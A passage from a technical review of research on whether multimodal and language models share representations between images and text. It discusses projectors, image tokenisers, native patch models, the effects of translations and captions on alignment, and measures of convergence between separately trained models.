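The first term is the usual error in predicting text, $e^l$ is an image state at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers to which the penalty applies. Adding the penalty made the strongest text features at image positions match something in the picture more than three times as often, on average. Without it, the late match that Venhoff and colleagues had seen in Gemma did not appear in Llama 3.1.

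Since the encoder and the language model were the same with and without the penalty, the tripling must come from the projector. Scores on ordinary image tasks changed much less. Most rose with Llama 3.1, most fell slightly with the smallest Gemma, and results were mixed with the larger Gemma. A model can apparently describe pictures about as well whether or not its image states consist of text features. A projector model could therefore score low on shared features even if images and text can share them, or score high only because its training encouraged sharing.

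The language model can use the resulting space. Kravets and colleagues changed the states at an object's patches by subtracting the text feature for that object or adding one for something else. This can change "a running dog" to "a running cat" in the model's description. The method was 35% better at removing objects and 47% better at replacing them than the best method that used only visual features.

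### Image codes and raw patches

Some designs remove the projector. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, converts an image into discrete codes that it treats like text tokens. According to *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, an image tokeniser turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes chosen from 8,192. These codes are part of the model's 65,536-entry vocabulary, and the model learned from about 10 trillion tokens of text and images.

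Chameleon can also produce pictures. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes how it generates 1,024 image tokens, which a separate network turns into pixels. Images in Chameleon therefore have a finite vocabulary and the same training task as text, which removes the asymmetry between the two at the output.

Image codes still don't share tokens with text the way languages share some words and digits with each other, so a photo of a dog and the word *dog* have no tokens in common. The codes also lose detail. Each one represents an area of about 16 by 16 pixels, which takes 6,144 bits to store in full colour, but a choice among 8,192 codes carries only 13 bits. The image tokeniser is usually a separately trained network, which is one of the features that also make the projector design hard to interpret. Models can generate images without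 discrete codes. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024) cites Transfusion, which generates them from continuous image tokens.

Native models that take raw patches come closest to treating images like another language. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch to see whether an image encoder helps. In one design, a single linear layer turned patches into vectors, and images and text shared all the other layers. In the other, an encoder processed the image first. With equal compute, the two designs performed about equally, though raw patches did slightly better in small models. After further training on instructions, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on questions about images when they took raw patches and 46.8% when they used an encoder.

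Some of these models had eight alternative subnetworks, called experts, in each layer, and learned which one to use for each token. In the first layers, most experts specialised in either image or text tokens. They were more mixed in the middle layers, then specialised again towards the end. Features for different languages follow much the same pattern, with more sharing in the middle layers. Mixed experts are evidence that images and text share parts of the network, but only weak evidence that they share concepts, because an expert that handles both may use different features for each.

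When Shukor and colleagues sent all image tokens to one subnetwork and all text tokens to another, the models performed worse than ones that learned where to send each token. Having only two subnetworks per layer may have put the separated models at a disadvantage, though.

### One set of weights for several kinds of input

Sharing can also happen inside the encoder. Sun and colleagues used a single network for images, video and sound, with one small tokeniser for images and video and another for audio. They reasoned that recognising a dog barking in a recording and a dog running in a video both require the concept of a dog.

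The network started from SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and text. Compared with SigLIP 2, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, fell slightly from 84.1% to 83.1%. Its accuracy in finding the right caption for a photo rose from 71.7% to 74.3%, while its accuracy in recognising sketches fell from 75.5% to 72.0%. The shared network was slightly better than the best specialist at finding the right recording for a description (42.2% against 41.7%), with the help of an adjustment to the scores that Sun and colleagues applied only to audio.

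According to the paper's abstract, joint training gives better results on each modality than separate training. The results don't quite establish this, because the separately trained models in the comparison learned from different data. The results do show that one set of weights can handle all three kinds of input without much loss in performance.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni*, ran a more controlled comparison. They attached different encoders to the same language model and trained each combination on 300 billion tokens. One encoder handled both images and sound and started from random weights. It averaged 1.3 points lower on six image tests than a pair of separate, already trained encoders, though it had only two thirds as many parameters. It transcribed speech more accurately, getting 2.14% of words wrong against the pair's 2.43%.

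They then started the shared encoder from the weights of a small text model, which reduced the gap on the image tests to 0.4 points. On a test of reading text in images, scored out of 1,000, this encoder scored 767, compared with 636 when it started from random weights and about 690 for the separate encoders. So layers that had only processed text were a useful starting point for processing pixels, but mostly for reading. On a test of spatial and relational perception, the encoder that started from text scored 43.4%, while the one that started from random weights scored 52.9%. The random start was better on half of the 16 image tests.

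This pattern suggests that text weights help most when the picture contains writing. Inputs can also share weights without sharing features. Shen and colleagues saw no need to mark tokens as visual or audio, because the vectors entering the shared layers are easy to tell apart.

### Is continuity the obstacle?

Text also becomes continuous once the model looks up its token vectors, so continuity doesn't seem to be what separates images from text. Raw image patches work about as well as encoded ones. Converting images into discrete codes gives them a vocabulary, but that vocabulary shares no entries with any language.

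Separate training is a bigger obstacle, since it makes a projector necessary and can leave image states far from text features for many layers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP and BEIT were both trained separately from GPT-J, yet the captions named the right animal in 59% of photos with CLIP and 13% with BEIT. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT with extra training in sorting images into categories, its caption score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's, although CLIP stayed ahead on a second set of images. The deciding factor seems to be whether an encoder's training taught it to distinguish the things that words distinguish. Telling dogs from wolves helps a model predict Finnish text, but it may not help a model fill in hidden patches of fur.

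Joint training from scratch might remove both problems, but the evidence is still indirect, coming from task scores and the behaviour of experts. None of these experiments measured how many features a photo of a dog and the Finnish word *koira* each share with the word *dog* inside one natively trained model.

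## What translations and captions teach a model

Training data links a language like French to English mainly through translations, but it links images to English mainly through captions. A translation is meant to keep a sentence's full meaning, whereas a caption describes only a little of what an image shows. If models need paired examples like these to form shared features, images are at a disadvantage even in a native model.

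### A flat in Toronto

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), quotes a rental listing whose English and French versions match closely. "Bright" corresponds to *lumineux*, "10ft ceilings" to *plafonds de 10 pi* and "large outdoor terrace" to *grande terrasse extérieure*. Someone who knows both languages could reconstruct either version from the other almost word for word.

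Now suppose the tenant photographs the terrace. Three people might caption the picture "Finally, dinner outside", "CN Tower at dusk" and "Gas grill for sale, barely used". All three are accurate, but they share no words, and none mentions the number of chairs or the pattern of the tiles. Nobody could reconstruct the photo from the captions, or predict from the photo which caption it would get.

This uncertainty limits training even when every caption is accurate. Suppose a model has to give the photo one vector $x$, as close as possible to the vector of its caption. If the three captions are equally likely and their vectors $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the best choice is the direction equally close to all of them:

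$$x = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + c_3}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad x \cdot c_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

The cosine similarity can average at most 0.58, whereas it could reach 1 with one faithful translation. Real captions of the same photo overlap more in meaning than these, so the limit would usually be higher.

### Training without translations

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each to test whether a model needs translations at all. Each model learned from 200 billion tokens, 80% in English and 20% in Finnish, an unrelated language. Sentences placed next to their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text.

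All four models ended up with nearly the same alignment. The clearest measure was a correlation between the two languages' hidden states that allows for any linear map between them. It reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of every model, well above the values for mismatched sentences and for an untrained model. In each model, between 50,696 and 51,051 of the 132,096 neurons (single units inside a layer) barely distinguished the languages. Raw cosine similarity was less informative, because translations scored higher than random pairs even in the untrained model. Names that both languages spell alike may explain this.

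Translations did seem to speed up the process. Leino and Tiedemann used a steering vector to make the models continue English stories in Finnish. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, steering harmed the stories' coherence least in the 5% model and most in the 0% model, but by the end there was no clear difference. The 0% model also kept slightly more neurons specific to one language. However, the number of these neurons grew in every model during training, so it may be a poor measure of alignment.

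The 0% model's training data may still have included translations. Leino and Tiedemann took 5% of every model's text from the translation collections to keep the subject matter similar, so some sentences may have appeared in both languages, though not side by side. Ordinary web text can also contain translations that filters miss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can align two languages without training on marked pairs, but weaker evidence that it can do so with no translations in its data.

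Shao and colleagues removed more, taking out every document that mixed two languages. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and either French, German or Spanish, first with these documents and then without them. The documents made up about 2% of the text. Only 14% of them were parallel, meaning they contained a text and its translation, while 72% switched between languages without translating, as forum discussions often do. The rest combined unrelated fragments, such as an English article and a French notice about Flash Player.

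Without the mixed documents, the models translated much worse. Their average score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the parallel documents, roughly 0.3% of all the text, raised it to 20.2, recovering more than four fifths of the loss. Putting back only the language-switching documents, about five times as many, raised it to just 12.4.

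Part of the fall came from answering in the wrong language. In a sample of 1,000 translations from English to German, the model trained on all documents wrote German 86.6% of the time. The model trained without mixed documents did so 43.6% of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English. Its German was also worse, with a BLEU score of 7.7 against 17.4, and it tended to lose details. In one sentence it dropped "immediately", and in another it changed a man's "kids" to his "family".

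Other tasks suffered much less. When a passage was in one language and both the question and the answer were in another, the share of exact answers fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. When only the question was in the other language, it rose from 21.7% to 23.2%. On tests of reasoning and understanding, some scores rose and others fell. This stability is weak evidence, because the models scored close to chance on several of the tests. For example, they scored around 50% at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, both with and without the mixed documents.

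### Why sentences stay aligned when words do not

Shao and colleagues' comparison of hidden states is more informative. They took 3,000 translated sentences and 2,000 translated words, and checked how often the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation (all figures are percentages, and the models have 24 layers, numbered from 0):

| Layer | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, no mixed documents | Words, all documents | Words, no mixed documents |
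|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

At layer 12, removing the mixed documents lowered the score by about one point for sentences and nearly 14 points for words. At layer 6, it halved the score for words.

One likely reason is that a sentence contains many clues. The sentence with "kids" is about a man who is a hero to his children and his wife. A model that confuses "kids" with "family" can still find the sentence's German translation, because probably none of the other 2,999 sentences is about a hero and his wife. A single word has no context to make up for the confusion. The sentence test is therefore easier, and even a rather vague representation can pass it.

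This also reconciles the two studies. Leino and Tiedemann compared hidden states and neurons averaged over whole sentences, so they could have missed a loss of precision in single words. Zhou and colleagues' single-language models likewise agreed far less on words than on sentences.

It's less clear why sentences align without translations. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that limited capacity may lead a model to reuse the same representations for both languages. That wouldn't explain the agreement between Zhou and colleagues' separate models. The simplest additional explanation is that people write about much the same world in every language, so their texts contain similar patterns for models to learn.

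### Documents joined to their translations

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, kept every translation and changed only where it appeared. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English web documents and machine translations of them into French or Swahili. In one version, each document and its translation formed a single sequence, so the model could use one while predicting the other. In the other, the same documents and translations appeared separately.

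Joining the documents made little difference to language understanding. At checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens, the average scores of the two versions never differed by more than 1.64 percentage points for French or 1.44 for Swahili, and neither version stayed ahead.

The effect on translation depended on the order of training. With joined documents alone, the BLEU score for French was unstable, at 0.24 after 80 billion tokens and 20.68 after 180 billion. The best results came from training on joined documents first, then on 20 billion tokens of separate ones. With 120 billion tokens in total, this order gave 34.03 for French, compared with 19.25 for separate documents only. For Swahili, the scores were 13.18 and 9.07. With the same total, the reverse order helped a little in French but lowered the Swahili score to 1.54.

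Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models used the English version of a text when predicting the French sentences that followed it. In the middle eight of each model's 24 layers, they blocked attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, between the French sentences and their English counterparts. They corrected for the effect of blocking attention to unrelated English text. The block typically cut the probability of the correct token by about half in models trained on joined documents, and by about a third in the model that had seen only separate documents. So even that model had learned to use a translation when one was available, though less well.

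Huang and colleagues didn't compare hidden states across languages, and both versions contained every translation somewhere. Still, the result fits the other two studies. Translations seem to teach a model to match exact words and translate on request, while much of the sharing between sentences arises without them.

### What captions leave out

Captions might likewise only add precision to a match that would exist anyway, or they might create the match in the first place. An influential study of incomplete captions, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, examined models like CLIP, which learn to place images and their captions close together. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ as the vectors for image $i$ and its caption, both of length 1, training reduces

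$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\tau\, x_i\cdot y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\tau\, x_i\cdot y_j)}$$

together with a second term that swaps the roles of images and captions. $N$ is the number of pairs in a batch and $\tau$ is a learned scale. The loss falls when an image moves closer to its own caption (the numerator) or further from other captions (the denominator).

The image encoder produces $x_i$ without access to the caption. Schrodi and colleagues argue that the best it can do is emphasise what captions usually mention, which tends to be the main object. Incomplete captions limit how close an image can get to its own caption, so training lowers the loss further by pushing images away from other captions. This separates images from text in general and is one of the proposed causes of the modality gap.

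To test the argument, they needed images whose content they knew completely, so they used handwritten digits and varied their thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption named the digit and every change made to it. They then shortened the captions and left the images unchanged.

With fuller captions, the models recognised digits and attributes more accurately, and the modality gap shrank. With complete captions, training closed the gap even when it started large. The models also became less biased towards digits. This bias is how much more the similarity of two images depends on sharing a digit than on sharing an attribute. In the image encoders of the smallest models, it fell from 0.41 when each attribute appeared in only some captions to 0.14 when captions named every attribute.

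In a further experiment, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models, each with a different property that every caption mentioned, such as colour or thickness. Each model became biased towards its own property, which shows that the bias is not specific to objects. What an image shares with text in these models therefore depends on what people write about the image as well as on what it shows.

They also trained three CLIP models on about 9 million captioned web images. One model received the full captions, another a random half of each caption, and the third a random quarter. Again, fuller captions gave a smaller modality gap. The full-caption model was clearly better than the half-caption model at finding the right caption for an image, although the two had almost the same loss on new data. So a low training loss doesn't guarantee good alignment.

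Even in a model trained on full web captions, images and text differ in their fine structure. Schrodi and colleagues took 100 categories in OpenAI's CLIP and ranked each one's neighbours twice, once by images and once by text. About half of the pairs of neighbours were ordered differently in the two rankings, as expected if the rankings were unrelated. With ten broad categories, the proportion was about a third. The measure is strict because it weights the order of the most distant categories as heavily as that of the nearest.

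A native model that predicts captions word by word doesn't have to compromise as much. For the terrace photo, it could give "Finally", "CN" and "Gas" a probability of one third each, then continue from whichever word appears. But unless it also has to generate images, training gives it no reason to represent the tiles if no text mentions them. In this respect captions are less like translations than like the language-switching documents, whose two parts share a subject but differ in content, and which were a poor substitute for parallel documents in learning to translate.

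### Learning from unpaired images and text

If languages can align without marked translations, images and text might partly align without captions. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) gave a single network images and texts in turn, without indicating which belonged together. Each modality had its own input and output layers, so only the shared network in the middle connected them.

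They offer a mathematical reason to expect a benefit. Suppose that images and texts both depend on some common factors, each through a linear relation with added noise. The precision with which anyone can estimate these factors depends on a quantity called Fisher information. For independent images $X$ and texts $Y$, it simply adds up:

$$I_{X,Y} = I_X + I_Y$$

For example, ten photos and ten sentences about a breed of dog can reveal more about its usual size than the ten photos alone, even if no sentence describes any of the photos. However, the proof assumes we already know how the common factors relate to each modality. The hard part for a network is discovering that a furry shape and the word "dog" reflect the same factor.

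The gains in practice were consistent but mostly small. When the network learned without labels, adding text improved accuracy on all eight image and video tests, by 0.35 to 3.6 percentage points. In tests with a single labelled image per category, adding text raised average accuracy on nine datasets from 45.5% to 51.4%. But the texts in those tests also had category labels, and the classifier started from the average text vector of each category, which amounts to pairing images with text by category. Texts on unrelated subjects brought no improvement. Unpaired images and text also helped the network classify sounds.

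The result closest to shared features comes from Gupta and colleagues, who compared each neuron's response to the picture with its response to the spoken words in 690 clips from television shows. For several neurons, the two responses were strongly correlated, more so than for any neuron in an untrained network, and the correlation grew during training. It was mostly higher for sincere remarks than for sarcastic ones, where the speaker's face and words often don't match. But a neuron that only detected which show a clip came from could also produce a correlation, so this isn't yet evidence of shared concepts.

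Research on matching models that are already trained also suggests that the coarse structure can emerge without paired examples. The method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) still ranks about 15% of wrong candidates ahead of the right match, compared with 0.06% for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pairs.

### Images as a bridge between languages

Krasner, Lanuzo and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment Through Contrastive Image-Caption Tuning*, used images instead of translations to align a model's representations of different languages. They took XLM-R, a text encoder already trained on many languages, and trained it together with an image encoder on 118,000 captioned photos. Each photo had a caption in only one of four languages (English, Spanish, Japanese or Hindi), so the training never matched a sentence with its translation.

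They then tested whether the encoder could find the English translations of sentences in 203 languages. In a second test, they trained a small classifier on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then applied it to other languages as well.

| Training | Correct translation found | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.5% | 43.8% |
| Photos with English captions | 18.3% | 48.0% |
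| Photos with captions in four languages | 55.7% | 51.3% |
| English captions with their translations, no photos | 62.2% | 61.8% |

Photos provided almost 90% of the gain that translations gave in the first test, but only about 40% in the second. Inference often depends on small words such as "not" or "all", and photos may do little to connect these words across languages.

The method also worked for Quechua, which XLM-R was not originally trained on. Adding Quechua captions raised the share of Quechua sentences matched correctly from 18.0% to 29.2%. The average over all languages fell to 50.4%, perhaps because the other four then had fewer captions each.

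These figures probably overstate somewhat how much images help. The captions in other languages were machine translations from English, so they kept the details that English speakers chose to mention. Someone writing in Hindi might have chosen different ones. XLM-R also seems to have had some hidden alignment already, since English captions alone raised its score from 0.5% to 18.3%. With those reservations, Krasner and colleagues show that incomplete captions can help align whole sentences across languages.

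### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a native multimodal model without caption pairs and then measured how well images and text align. Most work only varies the amount of captions. For example, Shukor and colleagues compared four training mixtures that contained between 20% and 45% captions.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, estimated how much other data can replace captions. For a small model learning to predict captions, a token of plain text was worth about 0.013 caption tokens, and a token from a web page with images among the text was worth about 0.18. Captions seem hard to replace, but predicting web captions also requires familiarity with their clipped style. The study included mixtures without captions, but gives results for these only for plain text.

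Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing experiment in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text and about as many tokens of other data, which was video without any text for one model and images with captions for another. They conclude that image-caption pairs are essential for understanding and generating images. Video without text was still useful. Training on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of other data, such as video, led to better answers than training on 100 billion tokens of questions.

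This doesn't settle whether captions create the alignment. By default, the models received images through SigLIP 2, an encoder that had learned from captions, so even the model trained without image-caption pairs benefited from captions indirectly. Tong and colleagues also trained every model on questions about images before testing its answers. Their main tests cover text prediction, image generation and question answering, and don't compare the models' hidden states for images and text.

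A decisive experiment would give native models raw image patches and vary only the pairing. One model would see each caption next to its image, another the same captions and images in separate passages, and a third no captions. The models would have to predict images as well as text, because an image without accompanying text has no effect on training in a model that predicts only text. Finnish without translations, by contrast, still gives such a model text to predict.

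The researchers would also have to filter out the visual equivalent of hidden translations, such as screenshots, street signs and articles that describe the picture beside them. Before any further training on pairs, they would compare the hidden states of new photos with those of matching and mismatched descriptions. They would test both single objects and whole scenes, because Shao and colleagues' results suggest that objects would be affected first. Patching could then show whether a photo's hidden state can replace a word's.

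If images of whole scenes stayed aligned with their descriptions when a model was trained without captions, images would share features with text for much the same reason languages do, and captions would mainly add precision. If the alignment disappeared, it would have come from the captions. The work on unpaired data makes some coarse alignment plausible, perhaps enough to tell animals from vehicles, but it used small shared networks or encoders that were already trained, not a native multimodal model.

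## Do separately trained image and language models agree?

An image model and a language model can arrange the same items similarly even if nobody connected them. They agree most on broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, and less on finer distinctions, although how much less depends on the measure. This evidence is about how the models arrange items, not whether they share features or have interchangeable states.

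### One world behind pictures and text

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on the same statistical model of reality. On this view, pictures and texts are projections of one underlying world, like the shadows in Plato's cave, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the structure behind both. They expect convergence to increase with scale, because few representations work well for many tasks at once and larger models are more likely to find them.

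They also give a mathematical argument, for an idealised world made up of separate events, some of which tend to happen close together. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occurred together from observations paired at random. At its best, the dot product of its vectors for two observations $a$ and $b$ is

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. If red and orange things appear together four times as often as chance would predict, the dot product is log 4, or about 1.4, plus the constant. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one text. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for texts, so an image model and a text model arrive at the same dot products, apart from the constant, and therefore at the same arrangement.

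Huh and colleagues mapped colours by how often they appear together in photos, then made a second map using language models trained on text. The two maps looked alike, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

Huh and colleagues point out that their argument fails if a picture or text leaves something out. For example, the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, and no picture plainly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect two models given such inputs to agree only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share. As a first check, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions. The language models agreed less with the image models as the captions got shorter.

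### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item $i$, they listed the $k$ pictures nearest to its picture in the image model, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$, and the $k$ captions nearest to its caption in the language model, $N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}$$

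The table shows this calculation for six invented photos with $k=2$. The image model is sensitive to backgrounds, while the language model relies on the kind of thing a caption names. Each list starts with the nearest neighbour.

| Item | Nearest photos | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | boat, dog on a sofa | dog on a sofa, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Dog on a sofa | cat, dog on a beach | dog on a beach, cat | 2 of 2 |
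| Cat on a sofa | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | 2 of 2 |
| Boat by a beach | dog on a beach, car | bus, car | 1 of 2 |
| Yellow car | bus, boat | bus, boat | 2 of 2 |
| Yellow bus | car, boat | car, boat | 2 of 2 |

The score is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 6, or 0.83. Random lists would score 0.4 on average, because each contains two of the five other items. With $k=1$, only the lists for the cat, the car and the bus match, so the score falls to 0.5, compared with 0.2 for random lists. With $k=5$, every list contains all the other items, so the score is 1 for any pair of models. A smaller $k$ is a stricter test for a given collection.

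Huh and colleagues used $k=10$ and 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models, and better image models agreed more with language models. The highest score was 0.16, so the lists shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. Random lists would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

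On the same Wikipedia pictures, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports a score of 0.143 between a recent image model and language model at their best-matching layers. Two image models scored 0.538, and two language models scored about 0.5. On two collections with better captions, the image–text score rose above 0.3, higher than the score between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained together on captions.

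Image–text scores also depend on which pictures are used. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, sorted the Wikipedia pictures by how much four image models agreed on where to place them. On a related measure, the pictures with the most agreement had image–text scores up to twice as high as the others. An average over 1,024 pictures therefore hides large differences between them.

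### What unrelated models would score

CKA, the other common measure, can be well above zero for models that have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this accidental similarity grows with model size. If a model's vectors contain more numbers than there are items to compare, some patterns will match by luck. In the experiments on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, the widest vectors had about 8,000 numbers. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ however wide the vectors are.

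The number of layers causes a second problem for both measures. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. Since larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, their scores can rise even if they don't agree more closely.

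Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by calibration. They shuffle the captions so that the pairing with the pictures is random, find the best score over all layers again, and repeat this many times. They then take the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if $\tau$ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if $\tau$ is 0.4. A perfect score stays at 1.

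They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only items very close to each other showed no agreement after calibration. So the models seemed to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

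Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on local neighbourhoods only. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' idea. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though, so some evidence for global convergence remains, but it is much weaker than before. The result is also more about whether agreement increases with model size than about how much models agree overall. All the models could agree fairly well without larger ones agreeing more.

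### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

A picture's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, and some may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions, with OpenLLaMA, a three-billion-parameter language model. With $k=10$, the score fell from 0.135 among the original pictures to 0.008 among 15 million pictures from the web. With $k=1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

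Koepke and colleagues explain the fall using the example of a photo of a car. A small collection may contain only one other car, which is then the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, the nearest photo might show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption might name the same make of car, whatever its pose. Both are closer matches than the old neighbour, but they belong to different items. When the collection grew to a million items, the average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for pictures and from 0.50 to 0.76 for captions.

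So with $k$ fixed, the test gets finer as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 pictures but the nearest 0.00007% of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues also tried $k=n/100$, which keeps the percentage fixed. Among 15 million pictures that means 150,000 neighbours, perhaps enough to include dogs of every kind. Adding more pictures of the same sort makes this region denser but doesn't shrink it, so the expected overlap doesn't change. The measured score was indeed stable, but it was not high, because $n/100$ is about 10 for 1,024 pictures, and $k=10$ gave only 0.135 there.

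The fall could still be a flaw in the score if it happened with any two models. To check, Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same modality in collections of up to a million, with $k=1$. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 throughout, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. These pairs had an advantage because the models in each came from the same family. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which come from different families, agreed less, but their score was still far more stable than the image–text score. The pattern was the same with other image and language models, and when layers were chosen anew for each collection.

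In a collection of 15 million, a score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what random lists would give. (The paper reports about 800 times, apparently using the chance level for one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so an overlap of 1% can only mean partial, coarse agreement. Most of the exact matches that remained in the largest collections were near-duplicates, such as two slightly different crops of one picture.

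The same thing happened with sound and video. Koepke and colleagues compared the language model Gemma 2 with an audio encoder on up to 100,000 captioned recordings, and with a video encoder on as many clips. In both cases, the score fell with fixed $k$ and was stable with $k=n/100$. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video encoder but no more with the audio encoder, possibly because captions of recordings are often very short. This test was smaller and used only one audio encoder.

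### When one picture has many captions

Some of the low scores do come from the measure. Koepke and colleagues took a collection with 11 captions for each image and added the captions one at a time, and the score with $k=10$ fell from 0.110 to 0.008. The ten captions nearest to a given caption may all describe the same image, while the ten nearest images must be different images. Then the two lists have nothing in common, even if the models agree perfectly about how the images relate to each other.

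CKA on the same data stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, so the overall arrangement hardly changed. The problem did not arise in the original test, which had one caption for each picture, but real collections of pictures and text are rarely paired this way.

### Captions of a thousand words

Koepke and colleagues also used a measure that compares the distances between all pairs of items, such as the 15 distances among six photos. It ranks each model's distances from smallest to largest and correlates the two sets of ranks. Researchers usually call it representational similarity analysis (RSA), but "distance-rank correlation" describes it better. It gives every pair the same weight, while CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the items differ most.

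With these measures, they tested whether image and language models disagree only because captions leave too much out. They had Google's Gemini describe photos from ImageNet at several lengths, from under 15 words to over 1,000. Agreement improved with longer captions, then levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

How closely image and language models agree depends on the measure. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between two image models given the same photos as a ceiling. Image–text agreement reached 83–92% of that ceiling by calibrated CKA, but only 51–58% by distance-rank correlation.

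They reduced each model's vectors to the directions with the most variation to find out where the models agreed. The distance-rank correlation between images and text was 0.75 with three directions, but only 0.55 with all of them. For two image models or two language models, the extra directions lowered the correlation by at most 0.02. The image and language models therefore shared a few broad contrasts but ordered the details differently. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* likewise finds most of the agreement in a small part of each model's space, though capturing it took about 100 directions with the neighbour score.

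Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information, since more information didn't close it. This is plausible, but other explanations are possible. The researchers represented each caption by the average of its hidden states, and an average over 1,000 words may blur the details that longer captions add. The ceiling is also generous, because both image models received exactly the same photos, while a photo and its description are always different inputs.

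One of their results fits poorly with the idea that the models disagree mainly about fine detail. Within single ImageNet categories, such as one breed of dog, the distance-rank correlation reached 77–85% of the ceiling, compared with 51–58% for all photos together. Two image models may also agree less within a category, which would lower the ceiling there and raise the percentages. Even so, the figures suggest that image and language models share some fine structure.

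### Do better language models still agree more?

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 pictures. They fitted a line relating benchmark results to agreement with DINOv2 for the 19 language models from the original study, and used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer models.

They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the newer models' average, and negative for worse ones. $R^2$ was 0.49 on a text-prediction benchmark and 0.30 on a common-sense benchmark, so the trend partly continued there. It was −0.58 for science questions, −0.66 for general knowledge, −1.41 for logic and −1.75 for arithmetic. On these four benchmarks, newer models scored higher than the old ones without agreeing more with DINOv2. With CKA and distance-rank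 correlation, the predictions failed on all six benchmarks.

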